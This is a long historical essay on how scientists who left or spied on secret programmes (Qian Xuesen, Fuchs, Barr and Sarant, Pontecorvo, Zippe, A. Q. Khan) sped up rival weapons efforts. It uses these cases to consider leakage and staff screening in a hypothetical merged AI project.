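| Summer 1960 | Moscow withdraws its advisers |
| November 1960 | A Chinese-built copy of the R-2 flies |
| March 1962 | The DF-2, a longer-range missile that Chinese engineers designed, crashes on its first test |
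| June 1964 | The DF-2 flies successfully |
| October 1964 | China explodes its first atomic bomb |
| October 1966 | An improved DF-2 carries a nuclear warhead to a test site in western China |

People usually measure what America lost by the last of these, which China announced on 27 October 1966, according to *Dr. Tsien of Red China*. A library catalogue describes Chang's book as the story of "one of the most monumental blunders" of the McCarthy era. The Los Angeles Times review of the book, *Nonfiction* (1996), suggested that China's Silkworm anti-ship missile might not exist if Americans had treated Qian better. The Silkworm is a poor example, because Chinese engineers developed it from the Soviet P-15 missile.

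Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear and missile programmes, thinks this view is a myth. In *Qian Xuesen (1911-2009)*, Lewis (2009) says that Qian linked the engineers to the politicians and was above all a cheerleader for spaceflight, but "was not the principal designer of any of China's rockets or satellites". Wang, however, argues that the Chinese government started its missile programme largely because Qian had come back. The two claims can be reconciled, since Wang's is about the decision to start the programme and Lewis's is about who did the engineering.

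Wang's claim fits the dates. Qian reached China in October 1955, and the defence minister soon sent him on a lecture tour of military bases. According to *A Place for One’s Mat* (Kulacki and Lewis, 2009), he reported to the Central Military Commission in March 1956, and the premier, Zhou Enlai, decided to create the committee that ran missile development. Few engineers could have won such a hearing so quickly. According to *Qian Xuesen*, a short biography, he then headed the Fifth Academy, the defence ministry's missile research institute, and helped to reverse-engineer the R-2.

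Soviet help had little to do with Qian. Nikita Khrushchev offered it because he needed Mao Zedong's support in the Communist movement, and would probably have done so whoever ran China's institute. A civilian project in Shanghai suggests how much this help mattered. Its leader, Wang Xiji, had also studied in America, at Virginia Tech, but he had no foreign instructors or equipment. His team's first design never left the test stand. A smaller rocket, which they fuelled with a bicycle pump, flew in February 1960 and reached 8 kilometres. Nine months later the military programme flew its copy of the Soviet R-2, a missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres. Soviet aid surely explains a good part of this gap, though the army also had more money and people.

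Once the advisers left, China had to rely on its own engineers, and many of the best had trained abroad. Wang counts 129 returned students who joined the Chinese Academy of Sciences between 1949 and 1956. Most held senior posts, and they filled about a quarter of all such posts in the academy. In 1999 China gave medals to 23 scientists for their work on its bombs, missiles and satellites, and nine of them had returned between 1949 and 1957. Four engineers whom China honours as the elders of its missile programme, Ren Xinmin, Tu Shou'e, Huang Weilu and Liang Shoupan, had studied in America or Britain and gone home by 1949, so American policy in the 1950s did not affect their return.

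During Qian's five years without clearance, American missile work moved on to long-range missiles and better guidance. This hardly reduced his usefulness to China, which was starting far behind. According to *Qian Xuesen Laid Foundation For Space Rise in China*, his new colleagues knew little about rocket propulsion, his own books became a key resource, and the first task was to teach. He had studied the V-2 in 1945 and could explain its principles, which suited a country about to copy the V-2's successor. He also knew how a large research laboratory worked, which goes out of date more slowly than secret information.

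Qian's judgement was not always good. In 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous drive to industrialise, he set an overexcited tone at a planning meeting. Within weeks the academy had promised a satellite by October 1959, but China did not launch one until April 1970. Kulacki and Lewis think his enthusiasm may sometimes have held the space programme back, though at other times only he could get the bureaucracy to move.

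All of these writers had thin evidence. Wang warned in the review of Chang's book that Qian and much of the Chinese archive were inaccessible, which left the account of Qian's life after 1955 "very sketchy". Kulacki and Lewis had newer Chinese histories, but political authorities had vetted these accounts.

We can roughly estimate the marginal leakage by supposing that, without Qian, China would have started a missile programme only when it could get Soviet missiles. That would have been in September 1956, when Moscow agreed to the first sale, or at the latest in October 1957, when it promised much more. Qian's report came in March 1956, so on this assumption he brought the start forward by 6 to 19 months. His teaching and organising presumably saved more time later, especially after the Soviet advisers left. A total of one to three years seems reasonable, though nobody can check it. That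 is a substantial gain from one person, but much smaller than the popular story implies.

### The scientists who did not help a rival

The Atomic Energy Commission's case against Oppenheimer was the most prominent of the purges. He had directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the atomic bomb, and in 1949 he advised against a crash programme to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. Officials also distrusted him because he had many Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and had given evasive answers to wartime security officers.

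A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case over four weeks in April and May 1954. It found him loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one. Smyth, who had talked of stockpiling scientists four years earlier, dissented.

Oppenheimer knew far more about nuclear weapons than Qian did about missiles, yet he stayed in the United States and remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton until 1966. The diplomat George Kennan later recalled that when he asked Oppenheimer whether he had thought of moving abroad, Oppenheimer replied, "Damn it, I happen to love this country."

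Robert Oppenheimer's younger brother Frank, also a physicist, had worked on separating uranium for the bomb. In 1949 he told the House Un-American Activities Committee that he had once belonged to the Communist Party, and he lost his post at the University of Minnesota. No other American university would hire him, and the State Department refused him a passport, so he could not take a job abroad. He raised cattle in Colorado for about a decade before returning to teaching, and in 1969 he founded the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco.

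David Bohm, a former student of Robert Oppenheimer's, did leave the country. In 1949 he refused to answer questions from the House Un-American Activities Committee, and prosecutors charged him with contempt of Congress. A court acquitted him, but Princeton University still let his contract lapse in 1951. He took a post in São Paulo, where American officials confiscated his passport. He later became a Brazilian citizen and moved to Israel and then Britain. The army had refused to let him work at Los Alamos during the war, so he knew few weapons secrets, and abroad he worked on the foundations of quantum theory.

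Bernard Peters, a German-born physicist and another former student of Oppenheimer's, left the University of Rochester for the Tata Institute in Bombay after a newspaper printed what Oppenheimer had told the committee in private about Peters's politics. India's nuclear programme grew out of that institute, but Peters went there to study cosmic rays. He had moved to Denmark by the end of the 1950s, and India did not test a nuclear device until 1974.

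### Why Qian's case turned out differently

Qian was a Chinese citizen, and China's government asked for him by name in negotiations with the United States, so he had somewhere to go. The Oppenheimers and Bohm were Americans, and the obvious rival, the Soviet Union, already had the bomb and many excellent physicists. Moscow would still have valued a defector with current secrets, but it did not need another theorist to set up an institute. China in 1955 had almost nobody who had helped run a missile laboratory, and it was willing to give Qian one.

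Bohm's career shows how much the harm from a researcher's departure depends on the host country. He left with a grievance at least as strong as Qian's, but he went to a university in a country with no weapons programme for him to join. A disaffected AI researcher who moved to a small foreign university without frontier compute would probably do as little harm.

Qian had no objection to military research, which he had done for a decade. He tried to leave only after the FBI came to suspect him and the government revoked his clearance. Better pay or promises about how the missiles would be used would not have prevented the loss, because it began with the government's distrust. Five cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and these are known because they were dramatic.

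A forced merger could repeat the mistake on a larger scale if its security rules shut out foreign researchers who were loyal and wanted to stay. Many of them would be citizens of countries that are building their own AI industries. The government's June 2026 order to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals, regardless of the individual, which suggests that the first round of screening might be crude.

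Finding such people other work might not be enough, since Qian was a professor at a top university and still left for China. Keeping them in the country for five years would make most of their algorithmic secrets worthless, because AI methods go out of date much faster than rocket engines did in the 1950s, but they would retain much of their tacit knowledge.

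## Spies and defectors from secret programmes: Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Barr and Sarant

Qian Xuesen went to China openly, after the American government agreed to let him leave. Most of the people who took knowledge out of the secret weapons programmes of the 1940s did so without permission. The physicist Klaus Fuchs stayed in his job and passed documents to the Soviet Union. The engineers Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant also spied, then fled to the Soviet bloc and built computers there. The physicist Bruno Pontecorvo defected in 1950 after years of work on reactors. Joseph Rotblat, by contrast, quit the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience and kept what he knew to himself. Fuchs probably helped a rival the most, and the usual estimate is that he brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two.

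### What Fuchs passed on

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain after Hitler took power. In 1941 Rudolf Peierls, a fellow refugee, hired him for British research on the bomb, and Fuchs was soon reporting to Soviet intelligence. He moved to Los Alamos in 1944, and by June 1945 he had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Peierls recounted this 50 years later in The New York Review of Books, in a review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*.

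After the war Fuchs ran the physics department at Harwell, Britain's atomic research establishment, and kept spying. American codebreakers exposed him by decrypting Soviet cables, and the British arrested him early in 1950. According to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs's treachery may have averted Armageddon*, he served nine years of a 14-year sentence and then moved to East Germany. Two others at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also passed secrets during the war. Another atomic spy, Oscar Seborer, had his spying stay hidden for 70 years, according to *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (2019).

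Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, read this intelligence but could not tell most of his colleagues about it. He suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and his colleagues did the research themselves, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). They credited him with remarkable intuition. His chief bomb designer, Yulii Khariton, knew about the material, but his team still had to check Fuchs's description because nobody could be sure it was reliable.

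The intelligence also achieved little until Soviet leaders wanted a bomb. A British report that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap, according to *David Holloway's Interview* (Nuclear Museum, 2018). As late as May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov were asking for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction.

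### How much time the Soviet bomb gained

Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet bomb programme lie between six months and two years. Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, said that spies had saved one or two years at most, because Soviet workers still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium themselves (Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017)). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, gives a year or two for all Soviet spying on the American programme. The similarity of these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because some cover one spy and others cover all of them, and some may be based on others.

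The crash programme took four years, from August 1945 to the first test in August 1949. If spying saved one or two years, it would otherwise have taken five or six. Soviet scientists admitted in the 1990s that much of the time was saved by avoiding mistakes. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built the bomb without spies, only more slowly, though he gives no figure for the delay. The country had trained strong physicists since the 1920s, and they were already studying nuclear chain reactions when Germany invaded, but they lacked uranium. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the American-led trust that bought up uranium controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply. He argues that the uranium shortage and the Soviet Union's ruined industry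 slowed the project most.

In 1945 a Soviet search party that included Khariton found 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town. Kurchatov said it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That may not have brought the bomb forward by a full year, but the find may have helped the Soviet bomb project nearly as much as the most damaging spy of the war did. The spies also could not prevent problems with plutonium production, which were one reason Kurchatov failed to deliver a bomb by 1947, as he had first promised.

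American forecasts give a rough check on how much espionage sped up the Soviet bomb, because they did not allow for spying. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that another country would need five years to build a bomb, or until 1951. The CIA's forecast that year was 1950 to 1953, according to *CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, one to four years earlier than these forecasts. Espionage explains only some of that gap, since Gordin thinks forecasters also failed to foresee how ruthlessly Stalin would drive a poor country towards a single goal.

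General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, was much less accurate. In June 1948 he wrote that the Soviet Union would have needed a decade to build a bomb even if America had sent it "complete blueprints" at the end of the war, according to War on the Rocks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 14 months later. Groves was right that blueprints alone are not enough to build a bomb, but he badly underestimated what the Soviet Union could do with the ones it had.

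Fuchs was much less useful on the hydrogen bomb. In 1948 he passed on an account of a conference held at Los Alamos two years earlier, and Soviet leaders set up two groups to study such a weapon. Yakov Zeldovich's group received Fuchs's material, but Igor Tamm's did not. Tamm's group concluded that Zeldovich's design would not work, and one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, proposed a different one, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in 1953. The American ideas that Fuchs had reported were misleading. A rival who relies on stolen research can inherit its mistakes, especially when the research is at an early stage.

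### Barr and Sarant in America

Joel Barr joined the Young Communist League in 1936 along with Julius Rosenberg, who later recruited him as a spy. The US Army's Signal Corps hired Barr as an electrical engineer in 1940 and fired him in February 1942, after the FBI matched his signature to a Communist candidate's petition. He then told Western Electric, one of the army's main suppliers, that he had left to find a better job. The company did not check, and less than a month after his dismissal he was working on secret airborne radar (Usdin 2005, *Tracking Julius Rosenberg's Lesser Known Associates*).

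Barr recruited his friend Alfred Sarant, another electrical engineer. Working from a flat in Greenwich Village, the two photographed more than 9,000 pages of secret documents on over 100 weapons programmes. That count comes from the memoirs of Alexander Feklisov, one of the pair's Soviet handlers, who had some reason to make it sound impressive.

The army tried to limit what any one person knew by assigning the parts of a weapon to different teams. This did not work on Barr and Sarant, because they helped plan mass production and had to understand how the parts fitted together. One of Barr's supervisors later told the FBI that the engineers in his department could walk into any section of the plant. A merged AI project that kept its teams apart would have the same weak point, since whoever assembled the final training run would need to know what each team had contributed.

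### Flight to Prague and Leningrad

In June 1950 the FBI arrested Greenglass, Rosenberg's brother-in-law. Barr was studying music in Paris, and Soviet intelligence sent him to Prague the day after the news appeared. He took the name Joseph Berg and said he was from Johannesburg. His wife learned that he was American only after 20 years of marriage.

Sarant's escape was harder. FBI agents came to his door in July and questioned him for a week. He evaded their surveillance and crossed into Mexico with his neighbour's wife, Carol Dayton. Polish intelligence officers hid the couple for six months, then moved them through Guatemala, Casablanca and Spain to Warsaw. Sarant took the name Staros, and about a year after leaving home he met Barr again in Moscow.

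The two men spent the next few years in Prague, where they led 30 engineers at a military institute. They designed a computer that used radar readings to aim anti-aircraft guns, and based it on equipment they had known in America. Their team had to make even basic electronic components itself. Barr said that Czechoslovakia was still using the system in the 1980s.

In January 1956 Barr and Sarant moved to Leningrad to run a secret laboratory. Three years later they completed the UM-1, a prototype digital computer for aircraft. It fitted on a kitchen table and used about as much power as a light bulb, at a time when leading Soviet designers preferred machines that filled a room. The UM-1 never went into production, but it won them the support of Dmitri Ustinov, who oversaw Soviet military industry.

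Nikita Khrushchev visited Barr and Sarant's Leningrad laboratory on 4 May 1962, and Sarant proposed a huge microelectronics centre, modelled on Bell Laboratories, in a city of its own. According to Usdin, Khrushchev agreed on the spot and gave the project Zelenograd, a new city already under construction outside Moscow. Party officials would not accept a foreigner as head of the centre, so Sarant became second in command, overseeing institutes that employed more than 20,000 researchers. He and Barr also kept control of their Leningrad laboratory, which developed a civilian industrial computer that won them a State Prize.

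Sarant lasted less than three years at Zelenograd. Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, and within months Sarant's enemies had him dismissed. He and Barr went back to Leningrad, where their team developed a fire-control computer that the Soviet navy installed in submarines. After a reorganisation in 1972 reduced his authority, Sarant left for an artificial intelligence institute in Vladivostok, where he died in 1979. Barr visited America in 1990 on a Soviet passport and was astonished that nobody from the government questioned him.

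### How much they added to Soviet electronics

The details in Usdin's book support a more modest claim about Barr and Sarant than the ones he makes. He calls them pioneers of Soviet high technology, and the book's subtitle credits them with founding the "Soviet Silicon Valley". But his account of Sarant's proposal to Khrushchev rests on an interview with Barr 30 years later, and the city was already under construction by the time of the proposal.

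Soviet engineers were also making progress without Barr and Sarant. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev had a working electronic computer by the end of 1951, while the two men were still in Prague. In 1962 Yuri Osokin, an engineer in Riga, produced an integrated circuit. The Soviet Union would surely have built a microelectronics industry anyway. Barr and Sarant, who argued early for small, mass-produced machines, may have brought it forward, but nobody has estimated by how much.

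Barr and Sarant contributed to Zelenograd mainly through their experience of how American engineers worked and their confidence to ask for a city, rather than through American secrets. Barr lost his last classified job in October 1947, two months before Bell Laboratories first demonstrated the transistor, so he could not have learned to make microelectronics from anything he had stolen. Their old designs were most useful in Prague, where the local industry was far behind.

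Barr and Sarant may have helped the Soviet Union more through the documents they passed on than through their later work there. By 1949, before either had fled, Soviet factories were mass-producing replicas of an American radar from blueprints Barr had handed over. The computers the two men later designed were good mainly by Soviet standards. A RAND Corporation journal called one the first well-engineered Soviet production computer, but added that it might not match Western ones. Despite the men's talent, Soviet bureaucracy and political infighting left them "further and further behind the West", as Ehrman puts it in *Half-Life*.

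### Pontecorvo's defection

Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian physicist who had trained under Enrico Fermi, vanished with his family in late summer 1950 while on holiday from Harwell. The British government said he had done little secret work. *Atomic secrets and governmental lies* (Turchetti, 2003) uses British archives to show that this was untrue. Pontecorvo had helped to design a Canadian reactor that supplied much of the knowledge for Britain's own, and he was an expert on instruments for finding uranium. A British engineer who visited Canada in 1946 said Pontecorvo's help was worth that of all the others put together.

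Whether Pontecorvo had been spying is still disputed. Frank Close's biography, *Half Life*, makes a circumstantial case that he had, noting that the Soviet Union somehow obtained blueprints of the Canadian reactor. A reviewer of the book in Times Higher Education thought he was very likely a spy. Ehrman, who also reviewed it, is unconvinced because Pontecorvo's name does not appear in the decrypted cables or in the Soviet files that have since surfaced. *Tinker, tailor, physicist, spy?* (Turchetti, 2015) also doubts it, partly because Soviet spy rings in North America recruited mostly English-speaking Party members.

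There is even less evidence that Pontecorvo helped the Soviet Union after he arrived. He said in 1955 that he had advised Soviet experts on atomic energy but never worked on weapons. Turchetti thinks his defection probably mattered more than any spying, because he brought tacit knowledge and could help with the uranium shortage, but concedes that nobody knows what he contributed. When he arrived, the Soviet Union had already tested its first bomb and found large uranium deposits in East Germany. Western colleagues with better equipment overtook him in his own research, and Close thinks he missed out on a Nobel Prize as a result.

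### Rotblat, Hinton and the people who kept silent

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. In March 1944 he was shaken to hear Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to leave. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds.

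Security officers suspected Rotblat at once. In their dossier, they alleged that he planned to return to England and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat says in *Rotblat Account* that the charges were easy to refute because they included dates, and that the intelligence chief admitted the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. A box of his research notes disappeared on the train to New York, and he never recovered it. When he sailed on Christmas Eve, Fuchs was still at Los Alamos and still had his clearance.

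Rotblat spent the rest of his career on medical physics and campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. He recalled that many colleagues with similar doubts stayed because they wanted to see whether the theory worked, some because they thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers.

Joan Hinton is a harder test because she admired China's revolution and moved there before it built the bomb. She had worked on two reactors at Los Alamos. The bombing of Hiroshima horrified her, and in 1948 she gave up physics and left for China, where she spent most of her life on dairy farms, designing milking equipment and a pasteuriser. In 1953 an American admiral denounced her in a magazine as "The Atom Spy Who Got Away". She laughed about the accusation in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times'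 *Joan Hinton dies at 88* (2010). Grimes (2010), in *Joan Hinton, Physicist Who Chose China Over Atom Bomb, Is Dead*, found no evidence that she passed on secrets or worked as a physicist in China.

Neither Rotblat nor Hinton, who both left for reasons of conscience, is known to have leaked, but two people are too few to establish a rate. Even if one in three such leavers leaked, there would be a 44 per cent chance that neither of these two did. A successful leak might also never come to light, as Seborer's long concealment suggests. The better reason to expect silence is that Rotblat and Hinton did not want anyone to use the bomb, and giving it to another government would have made its use more likely.

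Fuchs also had a moral argument, but his was for sharing the science. He said it was too important for one faction to own, and someone who believes that may feel obliged to share it with a rival.

### Loyalty, supervision and screening

Fuchs and Barr were committed Communists years before they saw a secret document. It is less clear when Sarant became one, but Party membership records that the FBI obtained in March 1944 listed his name. None of the three turned to spying because he resented security rules or a manager, so better pay or gentler supervision would not have changed their minds. Western Electric might have stopped Barr in 1942, however, if it had telephoned the Signal Corps about him.

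Pontecorvo fits this pattern less well. He had become a Communist in Paris in the 1930s, but he said he left Britain because of the witch-hunts and the pressure of security checks. Officials were easing him out of Harwell into a university post when he disappeared. Ehrman thinks Pontecorvo simply decided that a Communist would be better off in the Soviet Union. If so, the pressure was at most part of his reason for leaving.

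Pyotr Kapitsa is the clearest case of a scientist leaving a state project over how it was run. He wrote to Stalin in late 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score, and he withdrew from the committee that oversaw the Soviet bomb. He took nothing to a rival, but he had little chance to, because Stalin had kept him from returning to his Cambridge laboratory since 1934.

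Stricter screening can deprive a programme of useful work and lead to purges of its staff. In 1943 the FBI found Communist books and pamphlets in Pontecorvo's house in Oklahoma and reported this to a British security office in New York, but the reports never reached his file. Turchetti points out that if they had, Britain would have lost his work on reactors. After Pontecorvo defected, Britain began to investigate the private lives and politics of staff doing secret work, and the resulting purges affected about 200 people over three decades.

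A merged AI project would face this choice with thousands of people whom companies had already hired, often without such checks. Investigators could look for ties to a foreign state, which is roughly what would have identified Fuchs and Barr. They would find it much harder to spot someone with no foreign ties who believed, as Fuchs said he did, that no single faction should own the science. Some AI researchers already hold that view, and a government takeover of every frontier lab would give them a stronger reason to act on it.

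## The gas centrifuge: Zippe, Khan and the countries that built it on their own

Estimates of how much time Fuchs saved the Soviet Union depend on guesses about what its physicists would have done without him. The gas centrifuge allows a better comparison, because a few countries learned about it from someone who had worked on it elsewhere and many others developed it themselves. A gas centrifuge separates the rare form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction from the common form. Most nuclear power stations need uranium with slightly more of the rare form than natural uranium contains, and a uranium bomb needs much more.

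Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist who learned to build centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, reproduced the work in America within about two years. Pakistan took about six years to perfect its centrifuge, even though the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had brought stolen plans from the Netherlands. Countries that worked without foreign help took about two years on average, so the plans may have helped Pakistan much less than people usually assume.

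### Zippe's work in the Soviet Union and Virginia

Zippe studied physics in Vienna and worked as a scientist for the German air force during the Second World War, according to Wilhelm Exner's *Gernot Zippe*, an award foundation's short biography. The Soviet Union took him prisoner and put him to work in a closed research programme, where he and another captive, Max Steenbeck, tried to build a reliable centrifuge.

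The Manhattan Project concentrated its centrifuge research in Jesse Beams's laboratory at the University of Virginia. In 1941 officials gave this work nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, a competing way of enriching uranium. But Beams's machines kept breaking down, and the project dropped them in 1944. Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear weapons, describes in *Zippe's Centrifuges* how Zippe and his colleagues overcame the same problems in the early 1950s. He says that their solution contained no real secret and that engineers had known its main ingredients since before the Manhattan Project.

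The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956. According to Wellerstein, Zippe and his colleagues had persuaded Soviet officials to let them go early, and to pay them, on condition that they helped sell the technology in Europe. American intelligence agents intercepted Zippe that summer and eventually persuaded him to repeat his Soviet work at the University of Virginia, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. He signed a contract there in May 1958.

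Zippe had no Soviet documents, so he rebuilt the machine from memory. By July 1959 he could send his sponsors a progress report with photographs. With his experience and help from a small university group, he had needed little more than a year to revive a technology that the Manhattan Project had abandoned despite its far larger budget.

It is hard to say how long America would have taken without Zippe. Americans had shown little interest in centrifuges since 1944, because gaseous diffusion worked and centrifuges had a reputation for failing. His most valuable information may therefore have been that centrifuges could work. An AI researcher could similarly tell a new employer in one sentence that an approach it had given up on was succeeding elsewhere. The employer would probably gain less, since AI labs retry old ideas far more often than once every 14 years.

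### What classification did afterwards

Zippe's work in Virginia was mostly unclassified, and he travelled around Europe and the United States teaching people to build centrifuges. Physics Today credits the Virginia work with a new generation of machines in America, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Zippe had already been teaching the technology in public by the time American officials became worried and tried to keep it secret.

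The worry came from a February 1960 study by Union Carbide, which ran the government's Oak Ridge laboratory. According to Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (2015), Union Carbide thought that a highly industrialized country such as West Germany or Sweden could be producing bomb material in about five years. Israel or Brazil would need six and a half years, and Cuba or Egypt about eight, with help from a more advanced country.

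The United States then asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research, and all three had agreed by early 1961. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that the plan would succeed but thought it "worth trying". British experts objected that enough information was already public for someone to build an inefficient centrifuge that could still make material for a bomb. News of the talks leaked to a trade publication and then reached the front page of The New York Times, so many more people learned that centrifuges mattered.

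The United States also lost its best centrifuge expert because of classification. Officials told Zippe that a foreigner could not work in a secret field, so he returned to Degussa, his former employer in West Germany. By late 1966 only 495 Americans had ever held a clearance for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. Wellerstein thinks the rules left European scientists freer to work on centrifuges than American ones. Burr's documents suggest that this advantage was limited, since the West Germans and the Dutch soon introduced their own secrecy rules.

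### What Khan took to Pakistan

Khan joined FDO, an engineering company in Amsterdam, in 1972, soon after completing a doctorate in metallurgy in Belgium. FDO was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, the consortium that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had founded to enrich uranium for power stations. Khan spoke German and Dutch, and his employers had him translate technical documents about centrifuges.

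India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. In December 1975 he travelled home, supposedly for a holiday, and never went back to his job. He took copies of centrifuge plans, the names of companies that supplied Urenco with parts and materials, and more than three years' experience of how the project worked.

The plans Khan stole were of limited value, according to Montgomery in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. Urenco had already abandoned the design. The copies were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Khan had worked around the machines for a few years but had not designed them, so he presumably could not fill many of these gaps.

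Pakistani engineers therefore had to find out which details mattered and correct the errors. They also had to learn to make parts to a standard local industry had never met, buy abroad what they still could not make, and get large numbers of machines to work together. Khan's supplier contacts probably helped more with this than his plans did. Burr, a historian at the National Security Archive, writes that espionage was not enough to give Pakistan a nuclear capability, and that Khan's associates relied on secret purchasing networks to get equipment for the programme.

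Pakistan had been planning to build a simpler centrifuge of its own, and had to redo its plans for enriching uranium when it switched to Khan's. Montgomery cites an estimate by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that the design Pakistan finally used took six years to complete. Countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took two years on average, so the theft may have delayed Pakistan by four years.

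That is probably too harsh. Khan's design was harder to build than the designs that took two years, and several of the countries in the average, such as Sweden and Italy, had far more industry than Pakistan did in 1975. Pakistan might have needed three or four years to build a simple machine, and it would still have had to find foreign suppliers. A safer conclusion is that the plans saved Pakistan little or no time.

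Khan later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. He said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how to use what he sent them. Libya's programme failed. Iran had trouble with the first design, recognised it was poor, and could not test its first machine with a new design until 2009. North Korea did much better because it chose a superior Pakistani design and moved quickly to make the parts at home.

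Montgomery goes further and calls the spread of centrifuges a success for efforts to stop nuclear weapons, which seems too generous. Khan's network did expose its customers, because they all needed the same parts and Western intelligence agencies could follow the orders. In 2003 the agencies tracked a shipment to Libya from the factory that made it. But Pakistan built its first bombs with uranium from its centrifuges, and North Korea has used centrifuges to enlarge its stockpile.

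### Kemp's study of national programmes

Kemp, who had advised the State Department on nuclear proliferation, wanted to know whether countries needed someone like Khan to build centrifuges. He studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He also used declassified American and British government studies (Kemp, 2014, *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*).

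He gives the main figures in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a collection published the same year. Twenty countries had acquired centrifuges, and 17 of them began with small, simple machines that export controls do not effectively restrict. Fourteen developed these machines without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons. Groups of 10 to 20 engineers built prototypes in one to two years.

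Accounts differ slightly on how many countries built the gas centrifuge without outside help. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, puts the number at 13 in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. He adds that several of the countries that had help could have done it alone.

Set beside Zippe and Khan, the programmes compare like this:

| Who did the work | What they started with | Time taken |
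|---|---|---|
| Zippe and a small group in Virginia | His own experience, from memory | Little more than a year to a machine he could report on |
| Pakistan | Khan's plans, supplier contacts and experience | About six years to complete its design |
| Countries without foreign help | Public information and their own engineers | About two years on average |

Kemp concludes that nearly any country could now build a basic centrifuge, probably including most developing countries. He told MIT News that technology used to be a barrier, but that this barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. He therefore thinks governments should spend more effort on the reasons states want nuclear weapons. Most countries that could build them have decided not to.

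All 20 countries in Kemp's figures had acquired centrifuges, so 14 in 20 is not the success rate for countries that try. A country that tried for a few years and quietly stopped would be easy to miss. Kemp's one to two years is the time needed to build a prototype, which is still far from a plant that can supply a weapons programme. Union Carbide's forecasts of five to eight years were for producing bomb material, so Kemp's figure does not show that the forecasts were wrong.

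The phrase "without foreign assistance" also makes the study harder to use as evidence that leavers don't matter. It means that no government or smuggler supplied the programme, but its engineers could still read what others had published. Kemp says that nearly all the design information they needed was in the public domain, and much of it went back to Zippe's work. Many of these countries managed without a leaver of their own partly because an earlier leaver's knowledge was already public.

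The closest equivalent in AI is a researcher who joins an open-source group and publishes a method there. This gives the method to every lab that can use it, including labs that could never have hired her, whereas a researcher who joins a company gives it to a single rival with a reason to keep it secret. In a study like Kemp's, all the labs that used the published method would appear to have worked independently.

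### Tacit knowledge in weapons design

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that written information is not enough to make a bomb, which seems to contradict Kemp's conclusion. They drew on the history of nuclear programmes and interviews with weapons designers. Designers, they argued, also depend on judgement acquired through years of practice and passed on in person. If they stopped working and trained no successors, the world would lose part of this knowledge, and anyone who wanted a bomb later would have to reinvent much of it.

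One of their examples is Los Alamos. They recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Britain's experience also fits the argument. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and took more than five years to test one, even though several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Part of that time was spent producing plutonium.

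If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a programme's experienced people matter at least as much as its documents. Western governments acted on a similar belief after 1991, when they paid former Soviet weapons scientists to stay in their own countries.

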